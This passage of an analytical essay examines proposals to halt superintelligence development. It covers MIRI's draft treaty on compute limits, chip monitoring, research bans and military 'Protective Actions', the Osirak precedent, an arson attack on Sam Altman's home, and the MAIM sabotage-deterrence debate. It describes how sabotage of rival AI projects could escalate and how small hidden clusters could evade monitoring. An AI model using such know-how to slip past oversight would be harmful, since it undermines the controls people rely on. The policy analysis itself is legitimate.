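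Powerful states do not always obey these rules. More than 100 specialists in international law called the American strikes on Iran in February 2026 a clear violation of the Charter, in a letter that CPNN reposted as *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn*. They also quoted President Trump's remark that January, "I don't need international law." A coalition could probably bomb a weak country without legal penalty. But it would then lose much of the benefit Yudkowsky expects from lawful force, because other governments would see only that strong states bomb any country they fear.

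Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from the heads of technology companies make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. A widely ratified ban on superintelligence would not bind countries that stayed out, but it would make it easier to persuade the Security Council that a secret project to develop it threatened the peace.

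### The Osirak precedent

Yudkowsky gives Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, as an example of a strike on a country that had not agreed to be policed. On June 7, 1981, Israeli jets destroyed the reactor before it had begun operating, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said it had acted in self-defense because Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. It also argued that it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

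Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the reactor was subject to international inspections. Twelve days after the raid, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. But the Council imposed no sanctions, and Israel never paid compensation. The Osirak raid shows that a state can carry out such a strike and escape serious punishment, but as a legal precedent it counts against Yudkowsky.

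He also argues that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. This is possible, but the raid also led Saddam Hussein to start a much larger secret program to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Some historians believe that the attack made him more determined to build a bomb, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making one. A country that lost a data center might likewise rebuild in tunnels, or put its best researchers to work on methods that need fewer chips. Bombing would then delay the country's work, but it might also make the next project harder to find.

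### Private attacks

Yudkowsky's article addressed governments and called for laws and treaties. Some critics say his writing encourages individuals to attack AI companies, but this misreads the article's words. A more serious version of the charge is that a person who believes an AI company is about to kill his family may decide to stop it himself, whatever Yudkowsky intended.

In November 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* that police arrested a man the same day.

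The suspect was a 20-year-old from Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the authorities allege that less than an hour after the attack he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. According to court documents, he had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, among other crimes, and San Francisco's district attorney called the attack an attempt on Altman's life, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that a judge set a date in July for a preliminary hearing, and that new details about his mental health had come out by then.

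PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, said the suspect had no role in the group. He had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group said one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Altman published a photograph of his husband and their small child, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker.

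Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* three days after the attack. He condemned private violence and wrote that he wanted Altman to fear neither "fire in the night" nor anything else beyond the ordinary force of the law. He argued mainly that such attacks cannot work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, his employer would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had ordered. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would delay superintelligence only slightly. He compared a desperate attacker to a parent whose child really has cancer and who kills puppies to cure it, which does nothing to help the child.

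A reader objected that this comparison would not persuade the people who most need to hear it. An attacker probably sees Altman as a cause of the danger and hopes to gain time by removing him. Yudkowsky answers that someone else would soon take Altman's place. That prediction about the industry is likely correct, but a person who disagreed with it would need another reason not to attack. Yudkowsky's other reason is that people can avoid legal punishment by learning what the law forbids and obeying it, whereas nobody can predict or avoid violence by strangers who each decide for themselves whom to attack.

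This is a good reason to reject private attacks, and it also raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes. A government can avoid a strike by closing its data center, but a night-shift technician or a family living nearby cannot make that decision. For them, a missile from a foreign coalition would be about as avoidable as a firebomb. Another reader of the essay made the related point that states can be as capricious as private attackers if nobody holds them to their own rules.

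Yudkowsky also cites statistics showing that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. Some readers doubted the statistics, because successful rebels tend to play down their own violence afterward. A reader who had reviewed the research on protests put the chance that violent protest fails at 80 percent and the chance that peaceful protest works at 90 percent. Whatever the general pattern, a firebomb aimed at a well-known executive was likely to reduce sympathy for the movement, and Yudkowsky wrote that it had.

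He accepts that leaders of a movement have a duty to ask their followers to stay peaceful, but he does not accept that they must stop describing a danger because an unstable person might react badly. Under that rule, climate scientists and opponents of nuclear weapons would also have to stay silent. The suspect's reported fear of extinction connects him to the movement's ideas, but it does not show that a passage about airstrikes published three years earlier influenced him. Ehrlich is easier to blame for what followed his book because he had endorsed compulsory sterilization itself, whereas Yudkowsky had rejected private violence in writing since March 2023.

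## A treaty with inspections and military enforcement, drafted by MIRI

In November 2025, Scher and three other MIRI researchers published a draft agreement with fifteen articles. It covers who would inspect data centers, how strong the evidence for a strike should be and who would judge the strike afterward, which Yudkowsky's 2023 article said little about. The researchers offer the draft as an example for negotiators and describe many of its numbers as guesses.

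The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which would make the main decisions. In a May 2026 summary, MIRI says they might remain the only two. A Coalition Technical Body would propose the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Every member would promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in its territory from building it. Members would also promise to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable measures against projects elsewhere. They would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out.

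An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its technical rules are much the same, but it gives other countries far more say.

### Limits on training

The rules for a training run would depend on its size.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal. A run of this size costs about a million dollars.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first submit its code, give inspectors access to its data and estimate the total FLOP. It may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.
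- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Developers may add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to a model that already exists.

For a training run in the middle range, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A university in Ohio or Wuhan that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need both signatures. The technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

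The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below the compute used to train the largest models of 2025. By the middle of that year, between 50 and 100 models had passed it. People could keep using these models, partly because developers have published the weights of many of them and nobody could recall the copies.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says it would be better to limit what a model can do, but developers learn that only after training it, when it may be too late. The paper compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far, and who ought to brake. It admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, so the proposed limit of 10²⁴ is a gamble that this is too few. A 1974 treaty similarly capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but physicists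 knew what an explosion of that size could do.

### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can enforce limits on training only if they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and house it in a monitored facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger center and use them remotely.

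A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running without a break in a fast, low-precision number format, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴, the limit above which runs are banned. A hidden cluster of 100 H100s would reach that limit in 117 days. A data center with 100,000 would pass it in under three hours, so inspectors would have to watch the largest sites all the time.

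Those sites are also the easiest to find. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and satellites can pick out the transmission lines and waste heat of a data center that uses as much power as a small city. Inspectors might also visit aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need similar amounts of power, to check that nobody had turned one into a data center. To find smaller clusters, governments would study sales records, interview the technicians who build and cool data centers, pay owners to hand over chips, and stage fake sales to catch smugglers. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

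MIRI plans to have every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s monitored on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest would take two years, although the agreement itself sets a 120-day deadline. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters of about 16 chips. Most companies and universities would probably obey the limit, but someone determined to hide a few dozen chips might well succeed.

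New chips are easier to track. Scher (2025) estimated in an August talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that about three factories make the main processors for all AI chips. The dominant manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

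Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors have to distinguish training from the everyday use of finished models. They could install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips might also help. This would hinder training, which requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, but leave ordinary use mostly unaffected because it requires much less exchange. Where inspectors could not be sure, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher says research on these methods is still at an early stage.

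A member that suspected another of running a secret site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of its own territory. In practice, each would rely on its own spies and satellites to check on the other, which the draft encourages.

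### Why the authors would restrict research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on chips would soon fail without it. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, governments would have to cut the 16-chip limit at the same rate to keep unmonitored clusters equally harmless:

- after one year, 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 chips
- after two years, 16 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8 chips
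- after three years, 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of a chip

By then a single H100 would be illegal outside a monitored site. After a fourth year the limit would be 0.2 of an H100, roughly the power of a home computer. MIRI estimates that an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer machines. Governments would have to inspect people's homes or give up on the limit. MIRI doubts that such monitoring is possible and considers it wrong in any case. It presents the research ban as a way to avoid something close to Bostrom's Panopticon.

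By the same arithmetic, if the ban slowed progress so that the computing power needed fell by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 3, the limit would still drop below one chip in about seven years. To keep it above five chips for twenty years, governments would have to stop nearly all progress, holding the annual improvement to around 5 percent. Progress may also be faster than the authors assumed. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing model may fall by a factor of 60 each year. At that rate, the limit would be about a quarter of a chip after one year.

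Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Researchers might also find a different approach to AI that needs few chips from the start.

The ban would cover better ways to train general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across many sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. Officials would only monitor some of this research and would prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Scientists could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate models, as long as the work did not make AI more capable in general. That boundary would be hard to draw, because a method for training a medical model with fewer chips may well work for a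 general-purpose model too.

The website version restricted any improvement in the efficiency of the most advanced AI and all research into types of AI other than machine learning, the approach behind today's systems. The November draft restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify.

The paper cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. The act makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. It remains unsettled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher acknowledges that a general ban on AI research would face the same First Amendment challenge. He also compares such a ban to those on developing biological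 and chemical weapons, which few people regard as an attack on free inquiry. But almost everyone considers those weapons dangerous, while many scientists consider AI research useful.

### Article IX and the monitoring of researchers

Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers working near the boundary of the ban and to punish those who crossed it. Article IX requires penalties that are proportionate but severe enough to deter. The authors' notes mention the prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to build a superintelligence.

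American and Chinese officials could also interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and place auditors inside former AI companies. They could monitor these researchers' "employment status". In the website version, *Article IX* said "employment status and whereabouts". The narrower wording is much less intrusive on paper, but the November draft still expects governments to use their intelligence services, which could follow a researcher without any such clause. In his August talk, Scher answered an imagined question about researchers' freedom of movement by saying that governments could copy the methods the United States uses to stop soldiers and intelligence officers from defecting.

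How many people this would affect depends on how broadly officials applied it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, around a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. They want to concentrate on the small groups at the top. But if cheaper methods made smaller teams dangerous, officials would have reason to watch more people.

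Article IX would also apply to people who did their research when it was legal, and it sets no limit on how long a person can be monitored. A researcher could ask officials to clarify or change what the ban covers, but only governments can use the agreement's dispute procedure. She would have to rely on her own country's courts, which protect people far better in some countries than in others.

The authors would also use rewards. In 1994 the United States and its partners set up a center in Russia that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work, and the authors think similar payments could help AI researchers who lose their jobs. Treaty members could not dismiss or prosecute whistleblowers, and would have to offer asylum to them and their families.

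Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. A few people doing research on ordinary computers leave little for a satellite or an auditor to find. He also warned that monitoring human researchers would work less well once AI did most AI research, and it already does a growing share at the leading companies. Inspectors would then need to know what running models were working on, which would be much more intrusive than checking whether anyone was training a new one.

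### Protective Actions

If other measures fail, Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" without the Executive Council's permission. These include sabotage, seizure and military attack.

An attack under the draft treaty requires "credible evidence" that a government or other group is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. The draft does not define what makes evidence credible, and another article makes a case easier to build by requiring members to presume that anyone who carries out unauthorized training above the limits is aiming for superintelligence. That could include a drug company that spent a million dollars on an unapproved run, although an attack on it would also have to be necessary and proportionate.

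Under the draft treaty, a government should try trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa refusals and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it attacks. It may skip these steps in an emergency or when time is short. A large data center could pass the training limit within hours, so a government could often claim that time was short.

Members could then hack into a project's computers, seize its chips, disable its buildings or destroy its hardware by military force. They could not use the danger as a pretext to annex territory, change a government or take resources. They would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the judgment of the attacker's commanders.

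When the attack began, or as soon as security allowed, the attacker would publish a statement listing its targets, their link to superintelligence and the conditions for ending the attack. The attacker would have to stop once the coalition confirmed that the work had ended, once the other side handed over or destroyed its chips, or once the attacker decided that the danger had passed. The statement would give a government under attack a way to end the fighting. Outsiders could also check the attacker's conduct against it, which they could not do after a secret pivotal act.

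Other members promise not to treat a "measured" action as a provocation and not to respond with reprisals or sanctions. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance that former enemies form against an urgent common threat, and such a promise is easier to imagine among allies. But one member might call an attack measured while the member it hit called it excessive, and the two could disagree about whether the promise applied. Countries outside the agreement would not have made this promise, and the draft's appeal to self-defense would probably not make an attack on them lawful.

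MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries refused to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. If that is correct, members would seldom need force against a small country, which could not easily replace its chips. Force would matter more against a large country with its own chip industry, but using it there would also be most dangerous.

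### Who would review an attack

The Executive Council reviews every Protective Action afterward. If it finds that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can reprimand the attacker, call for sanctions or order the attacker to give up AI hardware. How much this review protects anyone depends on who sits on the council, and the two versions differ most on its membership.

| | Website version | November 2025 draft |
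|---|---|---|
| Who governs | A 15-seat council, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a yearly conference of all members | A council of the United States and China, which may add others |
| How the council decides | Mostly by majority vote | By consensus |
| Medium-sized training runs | No reply within 30 days counts as approval, unless officials ask for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
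| Challenge inspections | A majority of the council approves them | Both the United States and China must agree |
| Amendments | Any member can block one | The council adopts them alone |
| Review of attacks | The council reports to the conference of all members | The council reviews them alone |

Suppose the United States and Brazil had both joined the treaty, and the United States bombed a data center in Brazil. Under the November draft, Brazil could complain to a council made up of the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and no rule makes a member step aside from its own case, so the United States could block any finding against itself. If Brazil attacked another country, the United States and China could condemn it without any other country's agreement. Under the website version, a majority of fifteen countries could find against the United States, and no country would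 have a veto. Under both versions, the review would begin only after the attack. If Brazil had not joined, it would have no right to use the dispute procedure.

Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council by arguing that no agreement could work without both leading AI powers, and that a small council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They are probably right that neither country would let a majority of other states decide whether inspectors could enter its military data centers. Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had no authority above the two sides either, and several of them worked. For the United States and China, the November draft would work much like those treaties, but every other member would be accepting supervision by two governments it could not outvote, and could be bound by amendments it had opposed.

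A proposal posted by eva b would use the same technical rules but begin with a coalition of middle powers. They would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside the coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. This approach would spread authority more widely but be harder to enforce, because the coalition would be putting pressure on the two countries with the most advanced AI.

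### Whether a halt would concentrate power

*Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) called an earlier MIRI paper on the technical requirements for a halt an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objected to mandatory surveillance and kill switches in hardware, and to new government powers that officials could abuse. The complaint predates the November draft but also applies to it. The draft includes remote deactivation of chips among the methods inspectors might use.

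Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the centralized data centers, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers, but they think an unchecked race is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight and more economic and military power than anyone has ever had. A halt would give countries time to create institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already carries out extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They also say that narrow powers, shared control and transparency would reduce the risk of abuse.

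This reply assumes that a superintelligence would do what its owners want. MIRI's leaders forecast a less than one in ten chance that a race would end that way, so they hardly need the argument. It matters more to people who think that superintelligence is close and that alignment will probably succeed. For them, concentrated power may be the greatest danger, and a halt could be attractive even though they reject MIRI's forecast. People who think superintelligence is many decades away, or will never arrive, would be accepting government powers to prevent a dictatorship they don't expect soon, if at all.

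The powers in the draft are much narrower than Bostrom's freedom tags. A government would learn little about what its citizens say at home from a register of data center chips. But a halt would not stop governments from using the AI models they already have, including for surveillance and propaganda. The draft also leaves most of the safeguards for others to write, and none of its fifteen articles requires an independent court to approve the monitoring of a researcher. In a democracy, judges and journalists might expose an agency that used the research ban against the government's critics, but a Chinese researcher could not count on them to do so.

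The makeup of the council further weakens the reply. The technical body can exempt training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP if its Director-General considers them safe, and the council appoints the Director-General and can remove him. If the United States and China agreed, they could permit large projects of their own while forbidding everyone else's. Each could still check the other, which is better than control by a handful of executives, but two governments would decide who could have the most powerful AI in the world.

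### How long the halt would last and who could end it

The agreement has no end date, and its authors think the halt might need to last for decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
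- One cautious project, under global monitoring, would do the work.

World leaders might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the limits. These conditions appear in MIRI's discussion, which calls them open to debate, but not in the treaty's fifteen articles. Lifting the limits would require the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could prolong the halt indefinitely, even if every other country thought it was safe to end it.

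To leave the treaty, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, surrender or disable all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build a superintelligence. These terms follow from the belief that a single defector could kill everyone, but they mean that a government that withdrew could not return to its earlier position. One author said in an online discussion that he had little confidence in the particular terms and expected governments to negotiate them at length.

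The authors say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk a great deal but might also be too short. They prefer to prepare for a long halt because leaders could always shorten it later, though a single veto could prevent them from doing so. If leaders agreed, they could lift most of the restrictions quickly, since the chips would still exist.

Some AI safety researchers would prefer a controlled slowdown, in which developers kept improving AI up to the most capable systems they were confident they could control. They object that a research ban would also slow alignment work, because researchers would lose both better AI assistants and advanced models to test their ideas on. They have also tried out international halts in war games and report that the halts often broke down. If a real halt collapsed after twenty years, more countries might be able to join the race than could today,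 and alignment research might have advanced little.

Defenders of the draft reply that the council could grant extra computing power to safety researchers who showed they needed it. They also think people with more knowledge should decide the exact terms for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues call it "an irresponsible gamble" to rely on early AI systems to solve alignment, because those systems might be misaligned or not good enough at the work.

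The critics have a good point about the first condition for lifting the halt. During the halt, researchers could build a record of success only on models weak enough to be legal. MIRI itself expects the hardest alignment problems to appear only in much more capable systems, so even a long record might not show that a superintelligence would be safe. The council would eventually have to make a judgment without conclusive evidence.

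tetraspace, in *Alignment to Evil*, worries about leaving that judgment to governments, because authoritarian ones would help to set the terms on which a shutdown ended. The post also doubts that such governments could solve alignment, since a ruler who dismisses the people who bring him bad news will not hear that a method has failed. A council that included China could have this problem, and an American president who wanted to restart development could create it too.

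## Sabotage as deterrence between states

MIRI's draft treaty would work only if the United States and China first agreed to a halt. Governments can threaten each other's AI projects without any such agreement, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that powerful states will. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They foresee a deterrence regime, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

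### Why a rival would attack

A state that controlled a superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the state lost control of the system, everyone else would be in danger too. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project whether it succeeds or fails. This argument does not assume that alignment is very hard, as Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes does, because China would want to stop an American project even if it expected the engineers to control their superintelligence perfectly.

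Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help. It could turn a small lead into a decisive one. According to Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If a recursion made American research ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace.

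Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to respond in steps, which they call an escalation ladder:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the other side's developers are doing.
2. Agents secretly sabotage the work, for example by degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse.
3. Hackers openly attack a data center or the systems that power and cool it.
4. Armed forces strike the data center.
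5. The attacker threatens or hits targets that have nothing to do with AI.

These proposals treat physical strikes as a last resort, to be used only if milder measures fail. Each milder measure gives the other government a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether it needs to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat is credible at present because AI projects are easy to damage. The largest data centers give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

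"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that governments maintain this deterrence, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It says states should tell each other which projects they would attack and how, build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, and avoid fortifying them. Over time, they should also admit inspectors, so that no one attacks a data center that only runs consumer services. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their defenses against each other's missiles.

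Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want some of the same dangerous abilities that would trigger a pause, and because neither side could verify that the other had stopped. They also reject an American crash program to build superintelligence first, because China would probably detect and attack it. They suggest that if MAIM held long enough, states might eventually run a slow recursion together under joint supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits.

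### Whether MAIM already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that MAIM "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, yet it also tells them how to maintain it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the paper was predicting sabotage or recommending it. A defender of the paper conceded in a comment that it could have been clearer, and explained that it predicts that large AI projects are vulnerable and that rivals have good reason to attack them, and recommends that states keep the projects vulnerable as technology changes.

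Attacks in 2026 support the claim that data centers are vulnerable. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, calls such attacks a new front in war. But Ukraine and Russia had already been at war for years, and Yandex provides everyday cloud services. The attacks show that drones can disable a data center, but they don't show that fear of drones would stop a government from building a superintelligence.

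Deterrence also requires governments to believe that a rival's progress could ruin them, and there is less sign of that. In early 2026, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side seemed to believe this. He wrote that American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay there, while Chinese experts saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

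Chinese officials have since sounded more worried. Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, reports that in September China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from the closed environments where developers test them. As Gunitsky reports them, neither statement threatens sabotage.

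MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) asks why, if states have such strong reasons to interfere, nobody has seen them do more than restrict exports. Some sabotage may be secret. Hendrycks and Khoja say sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it, which is true as long as the victim knows it was sabotage. A company that blames a failed training run on its own bad code will not be deterred. The means of attack exist and the motive may be growing, but the deterrence regime is still mostly a proposal.

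### What nuclear deterrence had that MAIM lacks

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so neither had a reason to strike first. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on first strikes succeeding.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They say they used MAD mainly to explain the idea, and that a closer parallel is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produces a bomb. They think it is unfair to judge a plan for preemption by the standards of retaliation. This answers some objections, such as that a country might be unable to retaliate after being hit. But a government planning preemption still has to know when to attack, act in time and succeed.

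#### What a government would have to see

A data center looks much the same from outside whatever its chips are doing, whereas a volley of nuclear missiles is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) imagines American spies seeing China stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a bid for dominance. Spies could also miss a real bid. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised by how much it had achieved with modest hardware.

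False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of those but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. They would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If their government attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of the attacks would be mistakes.

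A recursion may not have a clear starting point either, since a state could move toward full automation in steps too small to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on vital infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Their example is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a change in who writes the code inside a laboratory can go unnoticed.

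Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need inspections to see what it was threatening to punish, and the threat would not be credible without them. The state could threaten other targets until its rival let inspectors in, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with ordinary spying and accept inspections later, because both sides would find them safer than guessing.

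#### How fast it would have to respond

Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique, thinks it might take days or weeks. In that time a government would have to notice the recursion, check the intelligence, agree on a response and carry it out. The ladder relies on pauses in which the other side can reconsider, so it would be of little use.

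A government that fears acting too late has an incentive to attack early. Its rival knows this and may strike first to protect its own project, even if neither side wanted a fight. Soon after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed it for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later quoted their warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

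Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed limits and regular talks would reduce it. They are right if governments already see superintelligence as a route to total dominance. Otherwise, a public doctrine of preemption could persuade governments to see it that way.

#### Software and scattered sites

If the decisive progress is a better algorithm, bombing a data center will not destroy the algorithm, because the researchers still know how it works and may have copies elsewhere. Developers also save versions of a model during training, so a team that discovers tampering can go back to an earlier one.

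Damage to hardware may be limited too. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of a project's chips and the rest kept working at the same rate, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. In the war games that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but he had not seen it stop either one.

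Spreading the work over many sites would make it even harder to attack. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. MAIM's proponents hope that AI-assisted inspections will eventually track smaller and more scattered projects, but Arnold objects that these tools do not exist yet and might come too late. If projects became hard to hack, states could threaten them only with missiles, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

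The threat of sabotage may not deter a state if sabotage would only delay its project. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses its program whether it gives the program up or rivals destroy it, so it might as well try, since its rivals might not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a government that tried. That government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. MIRI argues that for stronger deterrence, the attacker would have to threaten things the rival values more than its AI, which would bring a much greater risk of war.

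The target of sabotage can also make threats. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 US policy document that allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than risk starting a nuclear war.

### Earlier limits or stronger defenses

Critics disagree about what should replace MAIM. MIRI would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to see and destroy than a project in which AI recursively improves itself. This would delay some of AI's benefits, and it is a step toward the treaty MIRI drafted later the same year.

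Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that it could survive an attack without the country having to slow down. Both plans would remove the vulnerability to attack that MAIM depends on.

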